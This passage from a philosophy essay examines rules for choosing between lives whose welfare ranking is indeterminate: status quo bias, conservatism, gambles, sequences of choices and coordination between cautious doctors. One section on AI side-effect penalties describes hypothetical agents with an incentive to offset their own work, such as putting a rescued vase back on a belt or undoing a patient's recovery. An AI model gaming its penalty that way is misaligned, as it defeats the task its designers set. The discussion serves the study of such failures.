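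The same is true of precisifications. The objective-goods column alone can be enough to rule out moving from S to P, but the pleasure and desire columns together are not enough to rule out staying at S. If staying also had to be better in every column, both options would fail.

A calculation in the spirit of Rae's work on voting shows the size of the imbalance. Suppose that each of three precisifications is equally likely to favour a change or oppose it, independently of the others. If a change requires unanimity, a given precisification ranks the outcome below the alternative 37.5 per cent of the time. If it requires only a majority, the figure is 25 per cent. The difference comes entirely from cases in which two of the three precisifications favour the change but the unanimity rule keeps the person where she is.

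Rae's argument is weaker here than in politics, because overruling a precisification doesn't wrong anybody. But it still counts against the claim that the unanimity rule is neutral between views of welfare. Although the rule gives every view the same power to block a change, it heavily favours the status quo, which needs no approval.

St. Jules makes the complaint more bluntly in *Better difference-making views*, criticizing people who compare every option with a fixed default and give more weight to the ways they might make things worse than to the ways they might make things better. St. Jules argues that inaction isn't special for anyone who cares only about consequences. If two options have the same results, it shouldn't matter which we call doing nothing. Making the current plan the default is no better. Someone with recurring donations to a charity would need a stronger case to redirect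 them than she needed to set them up, which seems to St. Jules like status quo bias.

One suggested remedy is to treat each option as the default in turn and add up the results. We can adapt this to lives by adding up each life's smallest gain over each of the others. When E's pleasure score x is 100, the totals are −67 for S, −50 for M, −60 for P and −112 for E. M has the highest total wherever the person starts, so this method would bring someone back from E as well as keep her out of it.

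But the protection depends on x. E's total stays at −112 as x rises, while M's total is $50 - x$, so once x passes 162 the method selects permanent bliss. As with minimax regret, this happens because everything else counts as a large loss of pleasure when E is one of the defaults. The unanimity rule and the smallest-gain rule avoid this because neither takes into account how much a person at S is missing. It is therefore hard to remove the status quo's privilege while keeping everything that made the cautious rules attractive.

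St. Jules's objection assumes that only consequences matter, and many defenders of caution would reject that assumption. They still have to say what else matters and which status quos it supports.

### Reasons to keep what exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives the most direct defence in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011). He argues that we should be biased in favour of keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. To value a painting is partly to value *that* painting, and someone who would happily swap it for a slightly better one cares only about the quantity of value it contains. People can also value a thing because of its special relation to them, such as a worn-out pencil they have used for years.

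Nebel uses this idea to argue that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. One of his examples is Job in the Bible, who loses his children and later has ten more. Even if the new family was in every way as good as the old one, Job had reason to want the first children to live. Nebel also thinks the idea is a partial answer to the reversal test. A person may oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence, without believing that the present level is ideal, because either change would damage existing ways of life that she values.

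This gives S an advantage over P regardless of which scores higher, because a woman at S has particular friendships and abilities, and P would destroy some of them. It also partly breaks the symmetry, because moving someone from E back to S would end her bliss but need not destroy any friendship or project, since she has few left.

But the argument supports giving extra weight to existing things, and Cohen and Nebel both allow other reasons to outweigh it. The argument also has no special connection with determinacy, and combining a bonus for what exists with a requirement of unanimity favours the status quo twice. Suppose we count the value of preserving a life by adding three points to S in every column. S would then be worth 53 for objective goods and M only 52, so the unanimity rule would forbid the cure for chronic pain.

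This argument also fails to support many status quos. Nebel mentions cases of injustice and harm, where keeping things as they are preserves something bad. He also imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would see no reason to keep driving on the left in that case, because the practice has no value of its own. In the example of the worsening illness, the argument may even favour the operation, since doing nothing would destroy more of what the patient values.

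There is also some doubt about whether a thing's existence is itself the reason to conserve it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. If we apply this to lives, a friendship of forty years would score higher on objective goods than a new one. The comparison between S and P would already include that difference, so S would need no further privilege. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) similarly proposes that certain properties of a thing directly warrant conserving it, and presents this as a way to bypass status quo bias altogether.

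### Irreversibility, plans and consent

The value of being able to reconsider usually favours staying at S, since permanent bliss cannot be undone. But this value gives us reason to preserve the ability to choose, whether or not that means keeping the status quo. The woman whose illness is getting worse may lose the chance of an operation by waiting. If someone at E could return to S only within the first month, the same reasoning would favour bringing her back while it was still possible, since she might be able to choose E again later.

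People's plans give a better reason to respect the expected course. A woman who has arranged her job and family around a booked operation loses something if her surgeon changes his mind, even if the alternative is just as good for her health. This reason is strongest when she made the plan herself. It doesn't support a plan other people made for her, or a situation she never had the chance to plan around.

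The unanimity rule treats people alike whether or not they consented to their current state. Someone who chose P and is happy with it can object to a doctor who wants to restore her capacities. But if a clinic moved a woman to E without asking her, the fact that she is there carries little weight. The difficulty is that she would probably want to stay if anyone asked her now.

Economists and philosophers call this the problem of adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen observed that people in very bad situations may stop wanting anything better. Nebel answers that a woman whose husband dominates her has reasons to want not to be dominated, whatever she has come to prefer, so her preference doesn't determine what is good for her. This seems right about domination, which is bad on any acceptable view of welfare. We can't give the same answer about E, because the woman in permanent bliss is right to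 prefer E on the pleasure precisification. Someone who dismisses her preference because the procedure produced it has to either find fault with the procedure or take sides between views of welfare.

The objection to the procedure seems sound when she never agreed to it. But Nebel also describes cases in which people's present attitudes seem to have authority even though they didn't choose what shaped them. A disabled person may have projects and relationships that depend on her disability, and may reasonably regard her life as better for her than she would have expected from outside. If a contested life can produce such attitudes, the people living it have a claim to stay in it, and that claim grows stronger the longer they have lived it.

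### What the present state can reveal

Another defence of the status quo is that it carries information. In one version, mentioned by Xiao and colleagues, somebody has probably vetted an option that is already in place, so a person who can't examine every alternative may reasonably assume that it is good enough. Janhonen (2023), in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that status quo bias itself may be partly adaptive, and questions Bostrom and Ord's attempt to cancel it out.

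Rohin Shah and colleagues give the idea a precise form in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). Imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a fragile vase in the middle. Its instructions don't mention the vase. But people have been walking through the room, and the vase would probably be broken by now if they hadn't taken care to go round it. The robot can therefore infer that they want it intact. In outline, if $\theta$ stands for what people want and $s$ for the state in which the robot finds the world, then

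$$P(\theta \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \theta)\,P(\theta).$$

Shah and colleagues estimate $P(s \mid \theta)$ by working out how people with each possible set of preferences would have acted before the robot arrived. A state is the best evidence of people's preferences when they could easily have changed it and would have done so if they had wanted to.

Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to want P or not. Half of the patients who want P get it within a year of its becoming available, and so do 5 per cent of those who don't, perhaps under pressure from relatives. If the patient is still at S after a year, the probability that she wants P falls to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.95), or about 34 per cent. If P became available only yesterday, her still being at S is no evidence of whether she wants it.

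This is a serious limitation for contested lives, which, in the argument for caution, were expected to come from new technology. If nobody could have had E, nobody has turned it down. Likewise, a state that people had no power to change is not evidence of what they want. A vase standing where nobody walks would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it, and chronic pain persists in people who would do almost anything to be rid of it. A state may also reflect the wishes of whoever had power over it, so the condition of an abused person is poor evidence of what she wants.

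Even good evidence of this kind would mainly help a doctor estimate a life's score in the desire column. It would not settle a comparison whose result still varies between precisifications, although it might show something about how people ordinarily trade one good against another.

### Baselines for side effects in AI

Researchers on artificial intelligence face the choice between defaults in a practical form. An agent that pursues a goal may do damage that its designers never thought to forbid, such as breaking a vase on its way to a door. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from its reward:

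$$r(s) - \beta\, d(s, b).$$

Here $s$ is the state that results from the agent's actions, $b$ is a *baseline* state, $d$ measures how far $s$ is from $b$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The measure can be designed to count only losses, such as states the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared several baselines in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018).

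The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Its weakness is that the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a person who wants to eat it. Once he has eaten it, the starting state cannot be restored, so an agent with this baseline has an incentive to take the sushi away before he eats it. An agent looking after a patient could have a similar incentive to stop her from changing her own life.

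The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never done anything. Using this baseline removes the incentive to interfere with the sushi, because the person would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off the end of the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this *offsetting*. Similarly, a medical agent might cure a patient and then have an incentive to cancel the consequences of her recovery, because without its help she would still be ill.

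Under the *stepwise inaction* baseline, the agent compares the result of each action with what would have happened if it had done nothing at that step, given its earlier actions. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no incentive to put it back. Some effects take time to appear, so Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what would follow from each choice if the agent did nothing afterwards.

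The stepwise baseline has the opposite fault. In an example Krakovna discussed in 2020, an agent opens a door to leave the house, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will blow in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing more, so the stepwise baseline includes the broken vase and the agent has no incentive to go back and close the door. The inaction baseline would give it one, because the door would have stayed shut if the agent had never acted.

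This is the symmetry objection in another setting. If an agent has moved a patient to P, the stepwise baseline at the next step is P, and restoring her to S is a deviation the agent has to justify. The original inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to restore her, but also a reason to undo M. To tell these cases apart, the agent would need to know that relief from pain was the purpose of its work and that the lost capacities were damage. Even that may not be enough for P, because there may be no fact about whether the treatment did the patient more harm than good.

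## Uncertain outcomes and series of choices

Doctors can rarely guarantee the outcome of a treatment. The cure for chronic pain (M) might fail, and the treatment behind P (engineered mood with some lost capacities) might destroy more memory than anyone expected. Someone who follows the unanimity rule must then decide whether to apply it to the whole gamble or to each outcome. She could require that the gamble have a higher expected value on every admissible precisification, or that each outcome be determinately better than what would have happened otherwise. These two versions of the rule can disagree even when only a dollar is at stake.

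### The vacation boxes

The puzzle comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Doody (2019) describes a person who can't rank an Alpine ski vacation (A) against a beach vacation (B), even when one of them comes with an extra dollar. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes into which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the Larger box.

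| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Alps and $1 | Beach and $1 |
| Regular box | Beach | Alps |

Write A⁺ and B⁺ for the vacations with the dollar. On precisification $i$, the expected value of the Larger box exceeds that of the Regular box by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[u_i(A^+) - u_i(A)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[u_i(B^+) - u_i(B)\right].$$

Both terms are positive whatever $i$ implies about skiing and beaches. If the Regular box is the status quo, the gamble-level rule therefore lets her switch to the Larger one. But if the coin lands heads, switching gives her the Alps and a dollar instead of the beach, and if it lands tails, the beach and a dollar instead of the Alps. Neither exchange is a determinate improvement, so under the outcome-level rule she keeps the Regular box.

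### Judging each outcome

Schoenfield defends the importance of outcomes with a similar case. A donor can't rank a meals programme for the homeless against an arts programme for a poor school. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but he has forgotten which is which. As he gets into his car, he sees a man carrying a heavy suitcase east. Going east has the higher expected value on every value function, since the donor could give the man a lift. Schoenfield thinks it is still permissible for the donor to go west, because he is certain that neither direction will lead to a better result, and expected value matters only because it helps people get good results.

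Hare answers that people should do what they have most reason to do. The dollar is a reason to take the Larger box, and anything good about the Regular box is equally true of the Larger one, as far as the chooser knows. Doody thinks this answer is coherent, so he changes the case to add a reason for choosing the other option. The chooser can now either pay a small fee for the Larger box or roll a die for free. If she rolls a one, she gets the Regular box; otherwise she gets the Larger box.

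Suppose the fee is 10 cents. Paying guarantees her 90 cents on top of her vacation, while rolling gives her a five-sixths chance of a dollar, worth about 83 cents if she values small sums in proportion to their size. Paying has the higher expected value on every precisification. Yet five times in six, rolling gets her the same vacation and 10 cents more, and in the remaining case she can't rank the two results. Doody concludes that she may roll, because she knows that rolling won't turn out worse and will probably turn out better. If the free roll were her status quo, the gamble-level rule would let her swap it for an option whose outcome is never determinately better and is usually determinately worse.

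Both arguments assume that the vacations are on a par, so that neither is better. If the comparison is vague instead, as Broome believes, the person can't be certain that the Larger box won't contain the better prize, because on every precisification there is at least an even chance that it does. Rolling can also turn out worse than paying, with at least a one-in-twelve chance of this on every precisification. The arguments for judging outcomes are therefore much weaker for someone who understands contested lives in terms of precisifications than for someone who thinks those lives are on a par with the status quo.

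### Judging the gamble

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for taking the Larger box even if the prizes are incomparable. They imagine a person who can't rank being a lawyer, which pays better, against being a poet, which is more fulfilling. In their version of the boxes, a coin decides which career each option leads to, and one option adds a dollar to the salary. Fulfilment favours one option on heads and the other equally on tails, so these considerations cancel out. The financial considerations also cancel out, apart from the extra dollar, so nothing the person cares about counts against taking the option that includes it.

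Francis and Gustafsson also offer a more formal argument. Someone is *coin-flip indifferent* between two outcomes if she doesn't mind which side of a fair coin leads to which. Almost everyone is coin-flip indifferent between an apple and poison, and between poison and an orange. Francis and Gustafsson prove that this relation is transitive if preferences are transitive and people comparing two gambles ignore states in which both have the same result. Someone who is coin-flip indifferent in both cases should therefore also be coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange, even if she can't rank them. Swapping the contents of two boxes then makes no difference to her, so if one box also contains an added dollar, she should choose that one.

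Rules based on outcomes also have problems. Suppose such a rule allows a change if its outcome is never worse and sometimes better. The three states in the table are equally likely.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Alps and $1 | Beach | Alps |
| Second | Alps | Alps and $1 | Beach |
| Third | Beach | Alps | Alps and $1 |

The first gamble beats the second in state 1, and she can't rank them in the other two states. In the same way, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, so she could cycle through them forever. Doody avoids this by saying only that she *may* choose an option that is never worse and sometimes better. But he is not optimistic about finding a general theory without serious drawbacks. *Hard Choices Made Harder* sets out several plausible constraints that no decision theory for such cases can satisfy together.

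### Gambles on contested lives

A worse problem for a cautious doctor is that judging the gamble can permit a treatment that is certain to produce a contested life. Francis and Gustafsson give an example with the same structure. A job offers either $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values money and vacation linearly should take the fixed package. She may do so even if she doesn't prefer it to either of the packages in the coin toss.

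Suppose a treatment has an even chance of leading to an improved version of P, worth (63, 57, 41) for pleasure, desire and objective goods, or to a gloomier life with sharper faculties, worth (39, 45, 61). The expected value is 51 in every column, compared with 50 for the status quo, S. The gamble-level rule permits this treatment, although it would forbid the doctor to choose either life directly, because neither is determinately better than S. The doctor also needs more measurement than before, because he has to compare the *sizes* of gains and losses within each column. He still doesn't need a common scale for different columns.

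Information can now do harm. Suppose a free test would show which of the two lives the patient would have. A doctor who applies the rule after the test will refuse to treat her whatever the result, and she will stay at 50 in every column. Without the test, he would have treated her, and her expected welfare would have been 51. Free information never has this effect for someone who maximizes expected value on a single precisification.

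The doctor knows he would refuse the treatment if he were fully informed, but Francis and Gustafsson deny that this kind of knowledge is in general enough reason to refuse from the start. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that with full information she would prefer one of the bets, yet it can still be right not to bet. This point doesn't remove the downside of the test, though. To avoid that, the doctor has to skip the test or commit himself to treating the patient whatever it shows.

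Judging each outcome would protect patients better but would rule out most of medicine. An operation that gives 99 patients out of 100 the benefits of M, and leaves the other at (49, 49, 49), would fail because of the one bad result. A doctor might exempt risks of determinate loss, which he can weigh in the usual way, and refuse only treatments that could lead to a contested life. But if surgeons improved the bad result to (49, 49, 60), it would become a contested life, and the doctor would have to stop offering the operation even though it had improved.

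### From M to P to S

Even without uncertainty, a permissive rule can lead to losses over a series of choices. Someone at M may swap it for P, which is better for pleasure and desire. She may later return to S if she has the chance, because S is better than P for objective goods. She is then back in chronic pain and worse off in every column than she was at M. Doody considers this a fairly mild problem, because she may also refuse either swap. A rule that *required* her to make a series of losing trades would be much worse.

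If her current life is the default, the unanimity rule blocks the first swap, since P has 12 fewer points of objective goods than M. Every change the rule permits leaves her determinately better off, so any series of permitted changes does too. But if the default stayed fixed at S, the simple version of the rule would let her leave M for H, the milder painkiller, because H is still better than S.

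Williams's account can also prevent the loss, without privileging her current life. On its more ambitious version, choosing P over M means making up her mind that P is better. M is better than S in every column, so any precisification that ranks P above M also ranks P above S. She can't then take S without going back on that judgment. Unlike the unanimity rule, this lets her have P without letting her end up at S.

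In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss (2015) objects to Williams's theory and proposes alternatives that do not bind people over time. She argues that no rule of rationality is essentially about how a person's states at different times fit together. She also argues that we should understand people torn between interpretations of their situation by analogy with people torn between incommensurable values.

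The analogy challenges Williams's view. Suppose someone can't rank a career in banking against one in design, becomes a banker at 25 and switches to design at 40. It would be strange to call the switch irrational because she made an arbitrary choice at 25. Williams could reply that the person who chose P is bound by her current belief rather than her past choice. But that person knows she had no grounds for forming the belief, so it is unclear why she shouldn't be allowed to revise it.

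If she may revise it, she may also end up at S. A theory of Moss's kind could still give her a reason not to start. If she can foresee making the second swap, then taking P is a way of getting S, and she can reject P because M is better than S. This reasoning doesn't help if the second offer comes as a surprise. But by then M is no longer available, and it isn't obvious that preferring S to P is a mistake just because she used to have something better than both.

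The unanimity rule fits Moss's view surprisingly well, since it depends on the life a person has now and not on what she once thought. But she could also prevent the loss by taking contested lives freely and refusing anything determinately worse than a life she has already given up. That would allow the swap from M to P and block the one from P to S, but she would have to keep track of her past choices, and Moss would presumably ask why they should still matter. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley likewise uses a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that people can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a series of choices.

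### Packages of changes

The unanimity rule never makes a person worse off, but it can prevent her from becoming better off. Suppose two treatments are available to someone at S, and their effects add up.

| Choice | Pleasure | Desire | Objective goods | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First treatment only | +20 | −5 | −5 | No |
| Second treatment only | −5 | +20 | +20 | No |
| Both treatments | +15 | +15 | +15 | Yes |
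| A coin toss between them | +7.5 | +7.5 | +7.5 | Only at the gamble level |

If she considers the treatments separately, she refuses each of them and misses a gain of 15 points in every column. (Under the gamble-level rule, a doctor may toss a coin between the treatments but may not choose one, which is the reverse of Williams's verdict about Alpha.)

Judging whole plans solves the problem if one person controls both treatments and can have them together. If the treatments are a month apart, she also needs the right default. After the first treatment she is at (70, 45, 45). If her current life is the default, she must stop there, because the second treatment would cost her five points of pleasure. She can't undo the first treatment either, because that would cost her 20. If the default is her plan, as in Bewley's looser account of inertia, she carries on, because stopping would be better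 than finishing only in terms of pleasure, so it isn't a determinate improvement.

She may also doubt that the second treatment will happen. If its probability is $q$, the expected gain from starting the plan is $20 - 5q$ for pleasure and $-5 + 20q$ for each of the other two. Both are positive when $q$ is above one quarter. The gamble-level rule therefore allows her to start with only a 30 per cent chance of finishing, although she will probably be left with a contested life. The outcome-level rule allows her to start only if she is certain to finish.

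Planning does not help when nobody foresees the second treatment. If she turns down the first treatment this year and someone invents the second ten years later, she will turn that down too, even if having both would have been a large improvement. She may then reconsider the first, but only if it is still available. The rule gives her no reason to take a contested step now in the hope that a later option will balance it, and it is hard to see how it could give her one without permitting almost anything.

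The rule can also be too permissive when it is applied to packages. A clinic that wants to sell P could combine it with an unrelated treatment worth (+1, +1, +11). The package is worth (+13, +7, +1) and passes the test. The patient could have the other treatment without P, but that isn't determinately better than the package, so even the undominated version of the rule permits both options. How much the rule protects a patient from P therefore depends on whether her doctor considers the treatments one at a time.

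### The order of offers

When changes exclude each other, their order can determine where a person ends up, as it did with M and N. Suppose one treatment is worth (+10, +1, +1) and another (+1, +10, +1), and a patient can't have both. Each is a determinate improvement on S, but once the patient has one, a cautious rule doesn't allow her to switch to the other, because she would lose nine points in one column.

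This can be harmful when the alternatives are less evenly matched. Suppose that after the first treatment she hears about one worth (+9, +30, +30), and she can't have both. The rule doesn't let her switch, because she would lose one point of pleasure. If she had waited, she could have had the better treatment. The rule guarantees that she will end up determinately better off than when she began, but not that she will be as well off as she could have been by now. A person who expects better offers therefore has a reason to turn down an improvement, even though the rule is meant to favor improvements.

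A permissive rule would let her switch between the two evenly matched treatments, but it would also let her switch back to a worse version of the first, worth (+9, 0, 0). She would then have lost a point in every column. To allow the harmless switch and prevent the losing one, a rule has to depend on more than her present life and the latest offer, such as what she has given up.

### When several people are cautious

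The problem of packages gets worse when one doctor controls the first treatment and another controls the second. Each doctor's treatment would make the patient worse off in at least one column whatever the other doctor does, so neither treats her. They could agree on a joint plan, but each would have to trust the other to carry it out.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure among donors who dislike risk in the difference they personally make, measured against what would happen if they did nothing. In one example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. Each safe project saves two lives but does a small harm, equivalent to losing $x$ lives. Each risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both men choose risky projects, exactly one will succeed.

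If $x$ is small enough, each man prefers the safe project, because the risky one might achieve nothing. Together they save four lives and do $2x$ of harm. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm. Greaves and colleagues call this the collective defeat of *goodness*. It isn't quite self-defeat, because whichever man saved nobody would have preferred the safe result, given what he cares about.

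Another of their examples is closer to caution about welfare because it involves a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Bussaba and Rochana each choose one of two urns and bet on a ball drawn from it. Bussaba wins if her ball is black, and Rochana wins if hers is red. If they choose the same urn, they bet on the same ball, so one of them is sure to win. The first urn holds equal numbers of black and red balls, and a winning bet on it saves 10 lives. Nobody knows the proportions in the second urn, where a winning bet saves slightly more, say 10.5. If the chance of each colour in the second urn could be anything from 40 to 60 per cent, the lowest expected value of betting on it is 4.2 lives, compared with 5 for the first. If both women are sufficiently cautious, they choose the first urn and save 10 lives, but they would have saved 10.5 if both had chosen the second.

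We can build the same trap with precisifications. Suppose two doctors are treating one patient, and each follows the smallest-gain rule.

| | Even treatment | Uneven treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | (+2, +2, +2) | (+10, +1, +1) |
| Second doctor | (+2, +2, +2) | (+1, +10, +10) |

Each doctor chooses the even treatment, because its smallest gain is 2 instead of 1, and the patient gains 4 points in every column. The two uneven treatments together would have given her 11. All four treatments are determinate improvements, so both doctors were willing to act. Their mistake was that each guarded against a weakness in their own treatment that the other's treatment would have made up for.

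Maximin does better here if each doctor applies it to the patient's final life instead of to his own effect on it. If the second doctor chooses the uneven treatment, the first can leave her at (61, 61, 61) by doing the same, or at (53, 62, 62) by choosing the even one. He therefore chooses the uneven treatment, and the second doctor reasons the same way. They could still both choose the even treatments if each expected the other to do so, but talking to each other would be enough to prevent this. Under the smallest-gain rule, talking changes nothing unless they agree to judge their treatments together. Greaves and colleagues make the same point about donors. A group that is cautious about the difference it makes *as a group* avoids the problem, though it is hard to say why the group should include only two people instead of everyone.

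The argument is weaker when the doctors have different patients. If one patient gets (+20, −5, −5) and another gets (−5, +20, +20), their total welfare rises by 15 points on every precisification, but each of them has a contested life. Greaves and colleagues ask what a purely benevolent person would prefer, and they leave open whether other moral considerations might count against that preference. A doctor who refuses to gamble with one patient's life for a better total can say that his reason for refusing is one of those considerations. He can't say this when both treatments are for the same patient, because his refusal denies her the 15 points.
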